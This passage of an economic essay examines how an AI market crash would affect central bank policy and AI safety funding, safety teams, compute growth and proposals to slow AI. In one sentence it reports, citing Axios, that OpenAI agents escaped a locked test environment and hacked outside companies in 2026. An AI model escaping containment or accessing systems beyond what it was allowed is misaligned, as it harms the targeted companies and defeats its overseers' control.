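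The World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026) quotes Vujčić naming AI and government debt as the two risks that "stand out very prominently compared to the situation a year ago". Both could materialise at the same time. Hedge funds that lost money on AI shares would sell government bonds just as governments needed to issue more of them. The central bank could buy the bonds, as it did in 2020, but inflation was low then. With inflation above target, it would have to persuade investors that it was buying for only a few weeks to repair the market and would then sell the bonds again.

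Most euro area governments face a further difficulty because none of them controls the currency it borrows in. Vujčić thinks cuts to their deficits are overdue. Cutting now would give these governments more room to spend after a crash, but it would slow their economies while energy is still expensive.

### Raising rates early to avoid hitting zero

If policymakers have limited room to repair the damage from a crash, they have more reason to prevent it. Berger and Kissmer apply this argument to interest rates in *Monetary Policy and Asset Prices*. Before the 2008 crisis, most economists thought that a central bank whose rate might soon hit zero should cut early and keep policy loose, to build up some inflation before trouble came. Berger and Kissmer show that when the threat is a collapse in asset prices, the best policy may be to raise rates during the boom. In their model, the central bank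 has to act beforehand in either case, and its choice is whether to raise or cut rates.

Either raising or lowering interest rates now could leave a central bank better able to respond to a crash. Suppose the rate is 4% and a crash would call for a cut of six points, two more than the bank can make. If it raises the rate to 4.5% now and the boom grows more slowly, the crash might call for a cut of only five points, leaving the bank half a point short. If it lowers the rate instead and inflation settles a point higher, cutting to zero after the crash would bring the real interest rate a point lower. That would also reduce the shortfall, unless the lower rates had made the boom, and so the crash, much bigger.

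The case for raising rates in this model depends on higher rates making the crash smaller, and evidence from past booms gives little support for that. If raising rates instead brought an equally large crash a year earlier, the central bank would have half a point more room to cut rates, but the economy would lose a year of growth.

With inflation above 3% in 2026, the Fed would probably have to stop cutting its rate in a crash while the rate was still well above zero. Raising the rate to bring inflation down is the ordinary way to remove that limit. Berger and Kissmer's argument would become relevant if inflation fell back to 2% while companies kept borrowing heavily for AI. The Fed would then be tempted to cut its rate to perhaps 3%, which would leave it with even less room to respond to a crash than it has now.

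## What would a crash mean for AI safety work?

A fall in AI share prices would shrink the funding for safety work, because much of that money comes from AI companies or from donors who own shares in them. But a crash might also slow AI development, which would give safety researchers more time. People who worry about AI therefore disagree about whether a crash would be good or bad.

### Who pays for safety work

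*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates charitable giving to AI safety at about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some grants may be counted twice. The 2026 figure is about a quarter of one percent of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend on buildings and equipment.

More than half of this funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Nearly all of this money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expect Good Ventures to provide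 about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided more than $200 million in 2025, but that was for all its causes, including global health and farm animals.

| Source | Published budget | How a fall in AI shares would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams inside AI companies | Rarely published | Companies that lose money pay their staff partly from investors' funds |
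| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2026 | Its main donors have made much of their money in technology shares |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million expected in 2026 | It directs other people's donations, which may shrink |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million expected in 2026 | Its main asset is a stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic, its founders and staff | No amount set aside for safety | They plan to give Anthropic shares |
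| Government institutes | Britain's began with £100 million in 2023; Congress gave the American one up to $10 million in 2024 | A recession would reduce tax revenue |
| Independent evaluators | Mostly part of the grants above | AI companies also donate computing and access to models |

An AI crash could hit most of the donors in the table at once. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investors when Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic also took part. These four are behind about $1.15 billion of the $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, they account for nearly four-fifths of the total. How many AI shares each donor still owns is mostly private, and some have large fortunes outside AI.

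Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access and computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates but has used free access and computing credits from them. A crash would probably leave cloud companies with idle chips, so donating computing would cost them less, but a bankrupt company would donate nothing.

### Anthropic's shares

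Anthropic's November listing could change this. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three commitments, all in company shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged about $23 billion of their own shares, and Anthropic will add up to three shares for each one they give. The news site TechCrunch valued the three commitments together at about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95.

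Each $1 increase in the share price therefore adds about $1.6 billion to the value of the commitments. At the early December price of about $120, they are worth nearly $200 billion. If the shares then fell by 78%, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000, the commitments would still be worth about $43 billion, which equals 24 years of safety giving at the 2026 rate.

Safety groups cannot count on donations from Anthropic's employees and founders. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on everything from global health to animal welfare also hope for a share. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would reduce the value of their gifts. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing calls these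 pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell.

The Public Benefit Fund is especially exposed to a crash because it belongs to Anthropic and holds Anthropic shares. If the company got into serious trouble, it might cut its safety teams just as the fund, which could have paid outside researchers, lost most of its value.

### When FTX collapsed

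Safety researchers have already lost a major donor suddenly. The Future Fund, a foundation financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion within a year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, many of them for work on AI or pandemics. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

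Groups that had already received their money were also at risk. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, had received between May and September 2022. A charity may have to repay such a grant even after spending it.

Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost their funding to apply for help, and gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in November 2022. But its main donors' wealth had fallen because Meta's shares lost 64% of their value that year, and Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for long-term risks while it reassessed what it could afford.

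The field recovered from FTX's collapse in 2022, and Coefficient's safety grants more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. An AI crash would also leave most donors with some of their wealth, whereas FTX was a fraud that failed within days. But an AI crash would be worse in other respects. In 2022 one large donor could partly replace another, but in an AI crash the likely replacements would be losing money too.

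### Safety teams in the layoffs of 2022–23

Technology companies cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023 as interest rates rose and advertising slowed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt that the company itself had to repay. Within days he dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, including the team that studied bias in its algorithms. By May 2023 the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 to 55, according to figures the company gave Australia's online safety regulator.

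Microsoft and Meta had much more money, but they also cut teams. Microsoft reduced an ethics team of about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and dissolved it the following March, shortly after announcing 10,000 layoffs and a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. It kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Meta disbanded a team of about two dozen people who examined the possible harms of new products.

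Microsoft did not need the savings. At $500,000 per person, its whole ethics team would have cost $15 million a year. Managers more likely thought the work mattered less than launching products. A crash would make cuts to safety teams more likely, but they also happen during booms. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and it dissolved the team in May 2024.

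### What a shortage of cash does to a developer

A company that is running out of money is less willing to delay a release for testing. At its recent rate of losses, OpenAI would use up about $9 billion during a 60-day delay to a new model. A company with $100 billion in cash could afford that, but one with $20 billion would spend nearly half its cash before the new model earned anything, and its managers might settle for a shorter test.

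A company near bankruptcy also has less to fear from lawsuits. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would do $50 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society. A company worth $100 billion would have to pay the damages, so it has good reason to buy the safeguard. If the company is worth $1 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that. The safeguard is then worth $10 million to them, and they will be tempted to skip it.

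Safety rules that rely on liability would be weakest after a crash, unless developers had to carry insurance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

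### Selling a failed AI company

Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, was once valued at more than $1 billion. Its best-known engineers left before it went bankrupt. In 2024, Google rehired the two founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company's product has more than 20 million monthly users.

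A bankruptcy court's main task is to raise money for a company's creditors. When Character.AI put chats from minors' accounts up for auction, the first disclosed bidder offered $10 million and had existed for only a day, and its deal put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). State officials pointed out that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

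The final terms were better. In December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval ("Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction"). Adults' data will move to the buyer with the service, but the company says that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. Public pressure from more than forty state governments at once probably helped.

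A harder problem would arise if a leading AI developer were sold, because the buyer could copy its model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it without the team that had monitored it. When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data against its own privacy policy, American law makes the court appoint an independent official to examine the sale, but no similar rule covers the files that contain a trained model. The US government can block a foreign buyer on security grounds, but a domestic buyer with no safety staff might face no such check. In 2024, FTX's liquidators sold its stake of about 8% in Anthropic for roughly $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

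### Would a crash slow AI down?

The main argument that a crash would help safety is that it would slow growth in computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. The largest training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the investment does not pay off, companies may cut back sharply, and further gains would depend more on better methods than on more chips.

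*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing would affect AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the paper's theory, longer horizons come from more computing and better methods, and better methods come from experiments that also use computing. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the theory implies that their growth rates are proportional.

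Suppose time horizons double every seven months while training computing grows fivefold a year. Going from day-long to month-long tasks requires about 4.4 doublings, or two and a half years. If computing grew only 2.2-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would take 14 months and the same progress would take about five years. Using OpenAI's computing plans, Whitfill and colleagues projected that models would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under a simple extension of the trend.

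A reader of the newsletter by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, similarly concluded that a crash might slow AI more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. The reader argued that growth in AI depends on ever more money and people entering the field, and that a crash would interrupt both.

There is good reason to expect a smaller delay. The theory of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more computing power. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, having fewer new chips will delay AI progress less than the theory implies.

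Chips that companies have already bought will also keep working. The four largest hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and 2026 totals about $1,150 billion. If they halved their spending in 2027, they would still add $370 billion, nearly a third more. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 online post, argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies, since an excess of chips would make computing cheap and might leave AI developers no worse off. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research if demand fell.

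How much extra time a crash would give AI safety work depends on whether it causes a single setback or a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing. If a crash left the leading developer with a third of the computing it would otherwise have had, and growth then returned to fivefold a year, the developer would be only about eight months behind. Years of delay would require growth to stay slow, which would happen only if AI revenue could not pay for faster growth.

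### More time, less money

If a crash delays dangerous AI, the extra time helps safety research only if there is money to pay researchers. Suppose researchers expect to have four years before AI becomes dangerous, and a crash adds one more. If their annual budget stays the same, they can do 25% more work. If it falls by 40%, they can do only as much as they would have done in three years at the old budget. The crash helps only if the budget falls by less than 20%. If they had expected only two years, an extra year would make up for a budget cut of up to a third.

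This calculation may understate the value of the delay, because a year gained late in AI development may be worth more than one gained at the start. Amodei argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

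Safety groups would also find it easier to hire. If an AI company pays a researcher $300,000 in salary and $900,000 in shares each year, and the shares lose 70% of their value, the package falls from $1.2 million to $570,000. A nonprofit offering $350,000 then looks much more attractive. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so this could help a great deal. But some researchers would leave AI, and others who had planned to live on their shares while working for a nonprofit could no longer afford to.

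### Politics and competition after a crash

Activists disagree about how a crash would affect the politics of AI. Remmelt Ellen's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (April 2025) presents a crash as the best chance to restrict AI companies, because their executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste.

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anton Leicht says he thinks AI would keep improving after a crash, because the money for the next few years of computing is mostly committed. But he expects people who warned about AI to lose credibility, because they won attention by predicting faster progress than others expected. Politicians could treat falling share prices as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. *How I hope the EA community will respond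 to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same risk for groups that have predicted human-level AI within a few years.

Leicht's argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A warning based on that incident does not depend on AI companies' share prices. People worried about their jobs and pensions may still pay less attention to AI.

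Competition might not ease either, although developers that survived would have fewer rivals and might feel less need to hurry. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American developers short of customers would turn to military work because government spending is more reliable. It also predicts that China would be better able to withstand a crash, partly because its AI companies have more varied funding. Officials who saw China catching up would be less willing to accept delays for safety.

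Governments could use rescues to improve safety. After the American government rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 2009, Fiat had to meet certain targets to increase its stake in the company, including building a car in America that travelled 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. A government could likewise require an AI developer it rescues to admit outside testers, keep its safety staff and delay risky models.

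Hasty rescues seldom include such terms. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes the terms of the 2008 rescues as extremely favourable to the companies. In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University report, Asad Ramzanali (2026) wants Congress to prepare its reforms before a crash. *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), presents a crash as a significant opportunity for reform. *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of Ramzanali's report, first proposes curbing the industry's financial engineering. Someone who wants rules on testing models would have to draft those as well.

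### Is safety a reason to lean?

Raising interest rates to curb the AI boom might also improve safety if slower AI is safer, but people who want to slow AI for that reason have proposed much more precise methods.

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the idea, and that companies and governments will not be able to coordinate unless they prepare in advance.

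Dario Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries and talks with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland says he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

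| Method | Developers it slows most | When | Who checks that AI is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Indebted start-ups and data-centre developers | Over the next year or two, whatever AI can do by then | Nobody |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Leading developers | If it becomes necessary | To be decided, with the US government |
| Amodei's waiting period | Those with a much stronger new model | For 60 to 90 days after each such model | A government agency, testers and evaluators inside companies |
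| Lifland's pause | All leading developers | As soon as possible | Governments, under an international agreement |

Higher rates work badly by comparison because they slow the companies with the weakest finances, which may not be those with the most dangerous models. The richest developers would gain an advantage over their rivals. A rate rise also gives no one the right to inspect anything, and the central bank would reverse it when inflation fell, even if AI had become more dangerous.

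The time gained would be short too. If higher rates left a developer with 10% less computing, it would fall about 24 days behind, assuming its computing grows fivefold a year. A modest rise is unlikely to cause even that delay, since a full percentage point adds less than 3% to the yearly cost of chips. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He also finds that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. Developers can work around a shortage of one resource, and tighter lending for data centres would not stop them from doing so.

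Leaning against a bubble would reduce the money for AI safety. In an earlier example, a quarter-point rise in the return investors want cut the value of a fast-growing company by 11%. A fall of that size in Anthropic's shares would reduce its charitable commitments by about $22 billion, twelve times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

The designed slowdowns also have weaknesses. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's plan also needs new laws, while the Fed could raise rates next week. Someone who thought Congress would never act might prefer a crude slowdown to none. But the Fed would put people out of work for a delay that might last only a few weeks, and no one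 would be responsible for using the time well.

### Funding that would survive a crash

Donors can protect safety work before anyone knows whether AI is a bubble, most simply by owning fewer AI shares. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and in a crash AI shares lose 75% and everything else loses 30%. The donor would be left with $340 million if 80% of the money had been in AI shares, and $610 million if 20% had been.

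Some donors deliberately keep AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. They reason that if AI advances quickly, their shares will rise just when safety work needs the most money, and that if AI disappoints, the work will be less urgent. This works only if share prices closely follow the danger from AI. If prices crash while the technology keeps improving, as Leicht expects, these donors would have less money for safety work while it was still needed.

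An endowment could cover that case, but donors would need $45 billion to pay $1.8 billion a year forever from a 4% return. Ten years of the same payments would take only about $15 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's charitable commitments at the early December price. A ten-year fund suits people who think the most dangerous period is near. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to grow. That is a reason to spend even faster. Donors can increase grants now and also keep a few years' costs in cash or government bonds.

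Longer grants help only if the cash has already left the donor. FTX's collapse left its grantees with many promises that nobody could keep. Coefficient has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. Paying such grants in advance, or holding the money in a separate account, would protect the groups from a fall in the donor's wealth. Groups funded by a company that may fail should also take legal advice before spending all the money.

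Governments can spend steadily when donors cannot. A 0.1% levy on the four largest hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 would raise about $740 million, many times the initial funding of the British and American AI safety institutes. But revenue from the levy would fall in a crash, so governments would need to save part of it in good years or promise institutes fixed budgets for several years. Political change could also disrupt multi-year public funding, and government institutes need staff willing to work for much less than AI companies pay.

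Safety teams inside companies need a different protection, because donors cannot stop managers from closing them. If the law required risk assessments and outside testing, as Amodei proposes, a company short of cash could not legally skip them to save money. Bankruptcy courts could apply the same duties to anyone who bought a failed developer's models.

Evaluators could also become less dependent on donated computing. Chips would be cheap after a crash, and a government could buy enough for years of model testing. It would have to act quickly, with money already approved, because surviving AI companies would bid for the same chips.
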